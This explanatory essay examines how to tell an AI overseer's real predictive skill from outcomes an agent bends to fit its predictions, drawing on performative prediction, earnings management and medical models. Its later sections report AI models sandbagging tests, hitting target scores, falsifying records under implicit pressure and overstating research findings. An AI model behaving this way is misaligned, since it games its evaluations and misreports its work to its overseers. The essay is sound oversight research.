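# Telling Real Predictive Skill from Outcomes Bent to Fit an AI Overseer's Predictions

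## What does it mean for an outcome to be bent to fit a prediction?

An AI overseer is an AI system that predicts outcomes for a monitored agent, which may be another AI system, a person or a firm. It might predict how long a job will take, what it will cost, how many errors it will contain, or what score the agent will get on a test. People usually judge an overseer by comparing its predictions with what happened. That comparison measures skill only if the outcome would have been the same without the prediction, and often it would not. The agent may see the prediction and have some control over the outcome, so the two can agree because the agent changed the outcome to fit the prediction. Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1990s, in companies that adjust their reported profits to match stock analysts' forecasts, and have built statistical tests for it.

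In a hypothetical case, an overseer predicts how many minutes a coding agent will need for each task, and the agent can read the prediction in the task description. The overseer predicts 30 minutes for a task that the agent would otherwise finish in 22. Because the agent has seen the prediction, it runs some extra tests and submits its work at 30 minutes. The overseer also predicts 30 minutes for the next task, which needs 41, and the agent skips the last round of checks to submit at 30 again. Both predictions match the outcomes exactly, but neither is evidence that the overseer can tell a short task from a long one.

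Call the prediction p and the recorded outcome y. The unmanaged outcome, y*, is the outcome that would have occurred had the agent not responded to the prediction. The forecast error is e = y − p. Bending is any change in the outcome that the agent's response to the prediction causes, so its size is y − y*. The error then splits into two parts:

e = (y* − p) + (y − y*)

Here y* − p is the error the overseer would have made about an agent that ignored it, and y − y* is how far the outcome was bent. These parts are −8 and +8 for the 22-minute task, and +11 and −11 for the 41-minute task, so both pairs sum to zero. Anyone with the log can compute the sum but not the separate parts, because y* never happened and no log contains it.

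### Bending is about causes and not about motives

Whether an outcome y is bent to fit a prediction p depends on how y would change if someone changed p and left the task alone. Seeing y and p rise and fall together isn't enough, because a competent overseer predicts longer times for longer tasks, which makes them move together even without bending. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)] for the expected outcome for a case with features x when someone sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. If that quantity changes with ŷ, the prediction is one of the causes of the outcome.

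The definition covers both intentional and unintentional bending. An agent that pads its work to hide how fast it is bends the outcome, and so does one that treats the predicted time as a sensible budget and plans around it. People do the second without meaning to deceive. In *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) ran four experiments that used anchoring, which pulls people's estimates toward a suggested value, to lead participants to predict that they would finish a task early or late. The induced predictions changed actual completion times for tasks done in one continuous session, but not for tasks that took several sessions. The participants were predicting their own work, whereas an overseer predicts an agent's, but the result suggests that a prediction's effect depends a good deal on the kind of task.

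Time logs from software teams show how hard it is to infer a motive, or even a mechanism, from the numbers. Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026), a post on a blog about software-engineering data, describes records from Kultrix, a small product studio in Lviv, whose estimates are closer to the logged times than those in other data on short tasks. Oleksandr Padura, who runs the studio, credits the clickable prototype the team builds before estimating, which would make the accuracy a result of skill. In an older data set on the same blog, developers logged exactly one hour for 44% of the 1,525 tasks estimated at one hour. Perhaps they filled the spare minutes with other activities, hurried to finish within the hour, or did small housekeeping jobs at the end with management's knowledge. Shape of Code found no way to separate these explanations using estimates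 and logged times.

Developers may also have rounded their times. When a programming environment automatically recorded the times of 144 developers on different tasks, the spikes at round numbers were absent. A developer who writes down an hour because the estimate was an hour has bent the outcome, even though the estimate didn't change how long the work took. Rounding 53 minutes to an hour just because whole hours are tidy doesn't count as bending.

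Sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction is to influence the outcome. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe an "appraisal" view, which treats such influence as potentially good, and a "mitigation" view, which calls for modelling people's responses and correcting for them. An agent that reliably finishes in the predicted 30 minutes is convenient for a manager with a schedule to keep. It becomes a problem when the manager takes the small prediction errors as proof of the overseer's judgement and relies on that judgement where the agent cannot or will not cooperate.

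### Four ways to land near a prediction

Suppose an overseer predicts that four tasks will take an agent 30 minutes each. If the agent ignores the predictions and the tasks take 20, 27, 32 and 45 minutes, the predictions are off by 7.5 minutes on average.

Suppose first that the agent gets credit for finishing within the predicted time and nothing extra for finishing early. It then has a reason to bring near misses within the predicted time and leave everything else alone, so it finishes the 32-minute task in 30 minutes. The agent's reach is the largest distance over which it can or will move an outcome. Here that is 5 minutes, so the 45-minute task doesn't change and the average miss hardly improves.

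An agent that gets credit for hitting the predicted number exactly will move nearby results to it from both above and below. It now also stretches the 27-minute task to 30 minutes, but leaves the 20- and 45-minute tasks unchanged.

A different agent might treat the prediction as a hint about how thorough to be, and drift toward it on every task. If it closes a fixed share λ of each gap, then

y = y* + λ(p − y*), and so e = (1 − λ)(y* − p).

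λ measures how strongly outcomes are bent toward the prediction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). At λ = 0.5, every error halves, including the error on the 45-minute task that was out of reach before, and none of the four tasks takes exactly 30 minutes.

Finally, the agent can influence the prediction without changing its work. Suppose it posts a plan before the overseer commits to its predictions, and the overseer changes all four, to 22, 28, 32 and 42 minutes. Strictly speaking, this is not bending, since y = y* throughout, and if the plan is honest, the overseer has used good evidence. But an agent that can persuade an overseer to predict a particular number can choose one it is sure to meet.

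| What the agent does | Recorded minutes | Errors | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prediction | 20, 27, 32, 45 | −10, −3, +2, +15 | 7.5 |
| Pushes near misses over the threshold | 20, 27, 30, 45 | −10, −3, 0, +15 | 7 |
| Snaps to the prediction within reach | 20, 30, 30, 45 | −10, 0, 0, +15 | 6.25 |
| Closes half of every gap | 25, 28.5, 31, 37.5 | −5, −1.5, +1, +7.5 | 3.75 |
| Steers the prediction | 20, 27, 32, 45 | −2, −1, 0, +3 | 1.5 |

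Threshold pushing and snapping cause cases to cluster at the prediction, and the accountants' density tests are designed to detect such clusters. Moving every outcome a fraction of the way toward its prediction improves the overseer's average more here, without creating a cluster.

### Performative prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone, because a forecast published with enough authority would alter economic activity and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can change events. Let y = R(p) be the outcome that follows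 a public prediction p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The prediction comes true if p = R(p). If R is continuous, there must be such a point, because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal. Suppose an agent closes a fixed share λ of the gap between the prediction and y*, the outcome that would occur without the agent's influence. Then R(p) = (1 − λ)y* + λp. If λ is below 1, only the prediction p = y* comes exactly true, while at λ = 1 every prediction does.

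Machine learning came to the subject late because its standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, unaffected by the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In its example, a bank predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower a high interest rate because of that prediction, and thereby raises the risk. For a model with parameters θ, the "distribution map" D(θ) gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model. The model's performative risk, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ), is its expected loss on that distribution. Since θ affects both the loss and the data, a model can do well either by fitting the existing distribution or by shifting it to one where the model's errors are smaller, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,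 Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) studies the setting closest to the overseer's, where the outcome depends on the features of the case and the revealed prediction. It proves that a predictor that shapes its outcomes can look like "just a great predictor".

Performative prediction is broader than bending. It includes the case of the bank's borrower, who responds to the interest rate and may never learn of the forecast. The definition in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also covers predictions that defeat themselves. For example, a hospital model predicts that a patient will probably return within weeks, so the staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. Similarly, an agent might double-check its work because an overseer predicted many errors, which would make the overseer look worse at predicting than it is. The strength λ, which runs from 0 to 1, describes only movement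 toward the prediction.

### Company earnings as a parallel

Earnings per share (EPS) is a company's profit for a quarter or a year divided by the number of its shares. Analysts publish forecasts of EPS, and the consensus is usually the average of these forecasts. In the notation above, p is the consensus, y is the EPS the company reports, and y* is the EPS it would have reported if its managers had ignored the forecast.

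Managers can change y without selling anything more, because profit includes accruals, the adjustments accountants make so that revenue and expenses fall in the period they belong to, even if the money changes hands at another time. Many accruals depend on estimates, such as the future cost of repairs under warranty. Suppose a company with 100 million shares is on track to earn 49 cents a share against a consensus of 50. Ignoring tax, it can make up the $1 million shortfall by lowering its warranty estimate by that amount.

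The reasons for doing so are strong. Levitt (1998), in *The "Numbers Game"*, a speech by the then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, mentions a major company that missed its forecast by one penny and lost more than six percent of its stock value in a day. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. The two benchmarks that mattered most to them were the analysts' consensus forecast and earnings in the same quarter of the previous year. The executives said investors assume that a healthy company can always find one or two cents, so a tiny miss suggests hidden trouble. Some 78% would give up economic value for smoother earnings, partly because analysts find smooth earnings easier to predict. Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part, and what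 people say in a survey may differ from what they do, but they seem unlikely to invent answers that reflect badly on themselves.

All four patterns have counterparts here. Finding the last penny is threshold pushing. Levitt also describes companies that stash accruals in "cookie jars" in good times and draw on them in bad ones. This moves earnings toward the forecast from both sides, as snapping and share-closing do with outcomes.

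The best evidence that earnings respond to forecasts in both directions comes from Shore (2023), *Living up to Analyst Expectations*. When brokerages merge, they often dismiss analysts who cover the same company. The consensus forecast then shifts because an optimist or a pessimist has left, even though the company hasn't changed. Using 27 such mergers, Shore estimates that a forecast shift of one standard deviation moves earnings by 1.04 standard deviations, up or down, entirely through accruals. Shore calls this a one-to-one response. It is better read as an average response to a small change in the forecast, because if every company had λ = 1, none would ever miss a forecast. The reliance on accruals is also hard to reconcile with the survey by Graham and colleagues, in which executives said they would sooner change real spending than the accounts. That survey came soon after the Enron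 accounting scandal, which may have affected the answers.

Managers steer the prediction by hinting to analysts where the forecast should be, a practice called guidance. About four in five companies in the survey gave at least a little. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that forecasts tended to start too high and come down as the announcement approached, and that by the later 1990s they typically ended too low. The final forecast had a 66% chance of being too low when insiders went on to be net sellers of the company's stock, compared with 54% when they did not. The researchers could not observe conversations between managers and analysts, so they inferred guidance from this pattern.

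That walk-down also shows that the parallel is imperfect. Companies mostly want to beat the forecast, whereas an AI agent may have no preference between landing just above a number and landing just below it. The forecasters' incentives differ too. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please management gave its guidance too much weight, which made their forecasts less accurate but tended to win their banks underwriting business. Developers who select an overseer for small errors instead push it toward predicting whatever number the agent will hit. Accruals mostly move profit from a later quarter into this one, so the later quarter's profit is lower, whereas an agent that works slowly on one task doesn't have to make up for it on the next. Finally, a validator can often estimate y* for an AI agent by running the same task again with the prediction hidden, while accountants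 have to infer it because nobody can rerun a company's quarter without the forecast.

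## Why can an accuracy score not tell skill from bending?

Suppose a validator cannot rerun any tasks and has only a log of the overseer's prediction and the recorded outcome for each one. A skilled overseer and a mediocre one whose agent bends outcomes to fit the predictions can produce statistically identical logs. When they do, the validator cannot tell them apart with an accuracy score, such as the average error or the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, or with any other statistic computed from only the predictions and outcomes, however long the log is.

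### Two overseers with the same log

Let the unmanaged outcome be the prediction plus an error the overseer could not foresee, y* = p + u. Assume u averages zero and is independent of p, so the overseer is imprecise but not biased. If an agent closes a share λ of each gap between the unmanaged outcome and the prediction, the recorded outcome is y = p + (1 − λ)u, and the recorded error is e = (1 − λ)u.

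If u has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, then e is also normal, with the smaller standard deviation (1 − λ)σ, and is still independent of p. A better overseer, paired with an agent that ignores its predictions, could have unforeseen errors with that same smaller standard deviation. If both overseers' predictions have the same distribution, the pairs (p, y) have the same joint distribution in both logs.

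Suppose the predictions have a variance of 64 and u has a variance of 36, in minutes squared. Without bending, the outcomes have a variance of 64 + 36 = 100, and the predictions explain 0.64 of it. At λ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the errors falls from 6 minutes to 3, so the variance of the outcomes falls to 64 + 9 = 73. The predictions now explain 64/73 of it, or about 0.88, even though the overseer has no more information about the tasks than before.

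Other combinations produce the same figures. The combination in each row below gives a log with an error of 3 minutes, an outcome variance of 73 and an explained share of 0.88.

| Strength of bending λ | Standard deviation of u | Variance of y* | Share of y* explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 73 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 208 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 964 | 0.07 |

This argument depends little on u being normally distributed. Whatever shape u has, shrinking it gives errors that some honest overseer could have made. If u is normal, the shrunken errors are normal too, so that overseer would look ordinary. If a failed build always added ten minutes to the agent's time, the unmanaged errors would have a lump at +10, and at λ = 0.5 the lump would be at +5. Someone who knew about the builds would find a lump at +5 odd, but the log alone gives no reason to expect it at +10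 rather than +5.

The assumption that the overseer is unbiased is also generous. Suppose instead that the overseer draws its predictions at random, with the right average and a variance of 64, while the unmanaged times have a variance of 100. Predictions and outcomes are then uncorrelated if the agent ignores the overseer, but at λ = 0.5 their correlation is about 0.62. The log looks like that of an overseer who has real insight but exaggerates, because a prediction 10 minutes above average goes with an outcome about 5 minutes above average.

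Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write this ambiguity as an identity. If φ is the model whose predictions shaped the existing data and θ is the model under evaluation, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

They call the first term learning and the bracket steering. If φ is an overseer whose predictions nobody sees and the loss is squared error, the unbiased overseer above has a loss of 9 = 36 + (9 − 36), of which the validator sees only the total.

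### Outside knowledge that breaks the tie

The rows of the table differ in the variance of y*, so a validator who knows that variance can choose between them. Perhaps the agent did the same kind of work for months before anyone deployed the overseer, and its times then had a variance of 100. An honest overseer would leave that figure alone, but the log shows 73. The strength of bending follows from

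(1 − λ)² = Var(e) / (Var(y*) − Var(p)) = 9/36,

which gives λ = 0.5.

This calculation works only if the new tasks are like the old ones. If outcomes on the new tasks naturally vary less, with a true variance of 73, it will wrongly indicate bending even when the overseer is honest. The calculation also needs a fair amount of data. With 100 tasks and normally distributed outcomes, the standard error of a variance near 100 is about 14, so 73 is just under two standard errors below 100. With 400 tasks, it is nearly four standard errors below.

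Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that controlling for the features of each task does not generally separate skill from bending if the prediction is a fixed function of those features. Suppose that tasks naturally take 5 minutes per file, the overseer predicts 3 minutes per file, and the agent closes half the gap. Every task then takes 4 minutes per file, as it would if 4 minutes were the natural time and the agent ignored the overseer. All tasks with ten files get the same prediction, so the log has no record of how long a ten-file task would have taken under a different one.

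They also find three situations in which the records are enough. The cleanest is when someone has added random variation to the predictions. The second is when the overseer's formula is more complicated than the natural relationship. If natural times rise in a straight line with the number of files but the predictions curve upward, any curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. The third is when the predictions are coarse. If the overseer rounds to the nearest half hour, two almost identical tasks on either side of a rounding point get predictions 30 minutes apart, and a gap between their outcomes measures the prediction's effect. The last two methods need assumptions about how long tasks naturally take, which is itself in doubt.

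### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many useful predictions concern events that either happen or don't, such as whether the agent's code will pass a test. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, describes a "drift" model for them. If an event would have had probability q and the overseer predicts probability p, the event's new probability is λp + (1 − λ)q. (Chan writes this as αp̂ + (1 − α)p, with p̂ for the prediction and p for the original probability.)

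A hypothetical agent, left alone, would have an even chance of passing each test. The overseer has no information about the tests. It predicts a 0.9 chance of passing for a randomly chosen half of them and 0.1 for the rest. The Brier score, in the form used here, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25.

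| λ | Pass rate where the prediction is 0.9 | Pass rate where the prediction is 0.1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.09 |

An agent that can pass or fail at will could produce the last row by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each test and passing only when the number is below the prediction. The overseer is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Its log has the same distribution as the log of an overseer that can tell easy tests from hard ones.

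Complete bending is harder to spot with pass-or-fail tests than with task times. If an agent matched every predicted time exactly, the errors would all be zero, which would reveal the bending. But an agent that fulfils predicted probabilities still fails a tenth of the tests it is expected to pass, as it would under an honest overseer. Knowing the variance of y* doesn't help either, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on the overall pass rate, which is 50% with or without bending. The validator would need pass rates for individual tests, measured by running each one several times without the prediction.

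If the overseer is already calibrated without drift, then the average q among tests with prediction p is also p, and the drift formula returns p again. So drift can make a badly calibrated overseer look calibrated, but it doesn't change the score of one that was already calibrated.

### Calibration is always within reach

A responsive agent does not make the overseer's job hard enough for good calibration to be an achievement. Perdomo proves that, as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range, the overseer can efficiently find calibrated predictions, however the predictions influence the outcomes. This extends Grunberg and Modigliani's argument, which covered only continuous responses and gave no method for finding the prediction.

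The proof uses online prediction, a game in which a learner announces a prediction, an opponent who has seen it picks the outcome, and the learner adjusts. Existing algorithms let the learner approximately pass every check in a chosen set, such as whether its errors average zero on long tasks or on predictions above 0.8. They work however the opponent picks outcomes, so they also work against a real agent. The learner plays n rounds against the agent and then, for each new case, uses one of its n past prediction rules, picked at random. The remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly as 1/√n for many sets of checks.

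Perdomo also gives an example in which such predictions are useless. There are no features, and the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the prediction p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single prediction exactly matches the resulting probability. An overseer that alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated on average, and as the two numbers get closer it passes every check that varies smoothly with p. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here, and its predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. An overseer that always predicts 0 has an error of 0.01, because that prediction makes the event rare. A validator who ranks the two by squared error will prefer the second, even though neither has any predictive skill.

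Replaying the log with a different overseer doesn't expose the problem. Perdomo shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor that passes the right calibration checks is also "performatively stable", meaning that no rival in the comparison class has a lower squared error on the outcomes the predictor brought about. This comparison can be unfair, as task times show. A rival that would have predicted every unmanaged time exactly has errors of y − y* = −λu on the incumbent's log, while the incumbent's errors are (1 − λ)u. If u has a standard deviation of 6 minutes and λ = 0.5, both sets of errors have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. At λ = 0.75, the standard deviation is 1.5 minutes for the incumbent and 4.5 for the perfect rival.

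### Accurate models that harm patients

Medicine has a version of this problem because doctors act on predictions about their patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

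In an invented example, the two groups are equally large. Six-month survival is 60% for slow tumours, treated or not, and for fast tumours it is 40% with treatment and 20% without. A common measure of a medical model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 when the hospital treats everyone to about 0.71 when it follows the model, although nobody has learned anything new about tumours.

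A prediction lowers the accuracy score when it leads people to prevent the predicted outcome. This can be a good result, as when a school district helps students whom a model flags as unlikely to graduate, an example from *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022). Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting with one two-valued feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In that setting, a rise in AUC can accompany either harm or benefit, depending on the old treatment policy and on whether the predicted event is desirable.

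They also prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then using it changed nothing, because either patients got the same treatment as before or the treatment made no difference. That makes the model useless for treatment decisions, but it would reassure someone validating an overseer, who worries that the predictions did change something. However, the result relies on yes-or-no outcomes, for which the average determines the whole distribution. Task times are not yes-or-no outcomes, and the task-time overseer with λ = 0.5 is right on average both before and after bending even though its errors halve.

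### Why selecting for accuracy favours easy predictions

So far the agent has improved the overseer's score without the overseer playing any part. Choosing overseers by that score creates a further problem, because some predictions are easier for an agent to fulfil than others. Suppose an agent can't work faster than its natural pace but will pad its work to fill the predicted time. Its four tasks would naturally take 20, 27, 32 and 45 minutes. A good overseer predicts 22, 25, 34 and 43. The agent takes 22, 27, 34 and 45, so the average miss is 1 minute. An overseer that predicts 45 minutes for every task has an average miss of zero. Choosing the more accurate overseer therefore means choosing the one that can't tell the tasks apart, and the agent will spend 180 minutes on the work instead of 128.

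Forecasters have a standard defence against dishonest predictions, the proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. The Brier score is one. The guarantee rests on an assumption that John McCarthy spelled out in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out: the forecaster cannot influence the event. If the event's actual probability is r, the expected Brier score of a prediction p is

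(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

An honest prediction makes the first term zero. The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is. It is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Only an overseer with influence over the event can improve its score by making the event more predictable, and it may accept some error in the first term to do so.

Chan calculates which prediction gets the best expected Brier score in the drift model. If an event's original probability is 0.6, the best prediction is 0.65 when λ is 0.25 and 0.8 when λ is 0.4. When λ is 0.5, the best prediction is 1, although the event then happens only 80% of the time. For original probabilities below one half, the best prediction is too low instead. Chan also considers audits that penalise misreporting. Larger penalties bring the best prediction closer to the original probability, but under any strictly proper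 scoring rule the two are equal only if that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker standard of honesty, under which a prediction is honest if it matches the probability that results from making it. Even by this standard, the best-scoring prediction is almost never honest under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to predictions. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the resulting ones averaged 0.10. These were toy worlds with random linear responses, so they are weak evidence of how large a real agent's error would be.

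There may also be several honest predictions, some of which score better than others. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the prediction. If the AI published a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, readers' reactions would make that probability correct. The expected Brier score is equally good for 0.1 and 0.9 and worse for 0.6, so it gives the AI no reason to choose 0.1, which would probably leave the bank safe, over 0.9, which would probably ruin it.

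An overseer may also influence which task happens. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that can be applied to a manager who chooses between two agents by their predicted chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the overseer predicts both honestly, the manager picks the better agent and the overseer's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it predicts only 20% for the better agent and 25% for the other, the manager picks the worse one and the overseer's expected score improves to about 0.19. Nobody checks the false prediction, because the better agent never gets the job.

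Outcomes can be bent to fit predictions without the overseer scheming. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could arise, including a model that searches for the prediction with the best expected score, and selection among competing models. A developer who tries ten overseers on live agents and keeps the one with the smallest errors is selecting in this way. Ordinary retraining is less of a worry. Oesterheld and colleagues find that, under suitable conditions, it settles on predictions that are honest in their sense if each update fits the predictions to past outcomes and treats those outcomes as fixed. Which of these predictions it reaches depends on where it started, not on which is easiest to fulfil.

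Changing the score can remove some of the overseer's incentive to choose convenient predictions. Boeken and colleagues propose grading a forecaster on the estimated gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, so that it isn't penalized when an event is uncertain. Hudson proposes grading each forecaster against others predicting the same event, so that making the event more predictable helps its rivals just as much. Neither proposal detects an agent that makes whatever prediction it sees come true. If the agent produces the predicted frequencies, the estimated gap is zero on average. If the agent sees only one of several competing predictions and bends toward it, the overseer that made that prediction can beat its rivals without knowing any more than they do.

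## Do AI agents move their results toward a number they are given?

A log in which outcomes match predictions is less suspicious if the agent could not have bent its outcomes, or could have but had no tendency to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. An agent that finishes in exactly 30 minutes because someone told it to has shown the capability to bend its outcomes. It would show the propensity only if it finished closer to 30 minutes after merely seeing that prediction, and not when the prediction was hidden.

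Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. They compare it with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which lost credibility after Herb Terrace studied videos of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Experiments on whether agents bend their results toward a given number carry a similar risk, because when the instructions ask for a result, getting it is weak evidence of what the agent would do unasked.

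Nobody seems to have published a density test on an AI overseer's forecast errors, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

AI systems can already predict other agents' test scores quite well. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapts the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise. Its experts are language models playing different specialists. To check their accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results and removed one agent's success rate at a time. They then asked five of these specialists to estimate the missing rate, in a single round, from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents.

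With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the model, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the mean of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The high correlation on BountyBench slightly overstates the panels' skill, because predicting the average for each of its three task types already gives 0.79, and within a type the panels' correlation was only about 0.71. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, so the panels were relying on prior information about particular models.

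This study can't show whether agents are able or inclined to move their results toward a forecast, because the scores already existed and no agent could respond to the forecasts. But someone could publish such a forecast before the agent takes the test. Cybench, one of the three benchmarks, has 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points. GPT-5.1's average error there was 4.5 points, less than two tasks. If an agent knew the forecast and was going to beat it by that much, it could remove the gap by failing two tasks it could have solved. Raising a score to match a forecast would be harder, since the agent would have to solve tasks it would otherwise have failed.

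### Aiming for a score

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, come closest to testing whether a model can reach a given number. They told models to answer four-option reasoning questions at a stated fraction of their normal ability. They also built a "dial" for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that works without that instruction. The table shows the accuracy reached with the instruction and with the dial.

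| Requested share of normal accuracy | Claude Opus 5, instructed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructed | Qwen3.5-4B, with the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 35.6% |

Claude could clearly change its score a lot, but it missed the targets it was given. When asked for 60% of its normal accuracy, it should have scored about 58%, but it scored 98%. When asked for 40%, it scored too low. When asked for 20%, it got only 1.2% of the questions right. Random guessing would get 25%, so scoring that low requires knowing the right answers.

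The failure may occur because a model answering one question at a time has to choose at random which ones to miss, without seeing its running total. If so, the failure may not extend to task times, because an agent that is meant to finish in 30 minutes can look at a clock.

The dial is a small set of extra weights that Gan and colleagues trained to make Qwen3.5-4B imitate a weaker model. They measured accuracy at different strengths of these weights on one set of questions, picked the strength they expected to produce the target accuracy, and tested it on other questions. Accuracy missed the target by an average of 1.9 points. The model never sees the target, so the ability to bend results belongs to whoever sets the dial. A developer who knew the overseer's prediction could use the dial to make the prediction come true, but would have to calibrate it for each test, because a single calibration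 missed by 14.2 points on two public benchmarks.

An agent that pushes only near misses over a threshold needs a different skill, the ability to change some outcomes and leave the rest alone. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* that models can do this when instructed. They told seven models with publicly available weights to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer could facilitate harm. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by 19.6 to 39.3 percentage points on hazardous questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and by at most 3.8 points on harmless questions.

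### Underperforming without being told to

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. By 2024 they had shown that models would sandbag on request, and there were a few cases of models doing so without being asked. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral Large a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well, then told it to do its best on maths questions. It underperformed. To check that it was holding back, they added random noise to its weights, which normally makes a model worse. The best noisy version scored about 1.5 times as high as the original model. In a control condition where the note warned against doing poorly, the ratio was 1.08. For this model the comparison rests on a single set of trials.

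The result is evidence of inclination, since the instructions asked for the opposite. However, the model was avoiding a consequence and had no predicted number to aim at. Summerfield and colleagues describe a related experiment by another group that set an explicit limit. The model was warned that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% right, and it did worse with that warning than without it. This resembles threshold pushing, although a lower average does not show whether scores clustered just under 50%. In both experiments, the researchers also put the warning where the model would see it, and the model may have read it as a hint about what they wanted.

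Evidence from 2026 that models underperform without being instructed to is weaker. When Qi and colleagues told their seven models only that they were being evaluated, the models' accuracy tended to fall slightly on hazardous questions relative to harmless ones.

Another of their tasks is closer to the case of the developers who logged exactly an hour because that was the estimate. The models had to fill in records, such as tax reports and disclosures of water damage, from facts they had been given. Raising the stakes had mixed effects. But when the prompt included an implicit reporting line, an internal rule that conflicted with the facts, the average share of false records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. Nobody explicitly told the models to falsify anything, so this is some evidence that they were inclined to, though the rule did give them a reason. If the pattern holds for overseers, an agent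 may be more likely to move its results toward a prediction when it thinks its employer expects that answer than when it merely gets a bonus for matching it.

### Research agents and the findings people want

An AI agent can change its result without altering the data, either by choosing among reasonable analyses or by changing what it concludes from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, analyse data that 73 human teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

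The instruction barely changed Claude Code's estimates. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 instructed runs, compared with 2 of 20 neutral ones. Codex did so in 5 instructed runs and 3 neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

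Claude Code seldom reached a verdict of support by loosening a stated standard, and more often had not stated one. Twelve of its 20 instructed plans contained no rule for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a verdict of support. Nine neutral plans also lacked a rule, but only 2 of those runs ended in that verdict.

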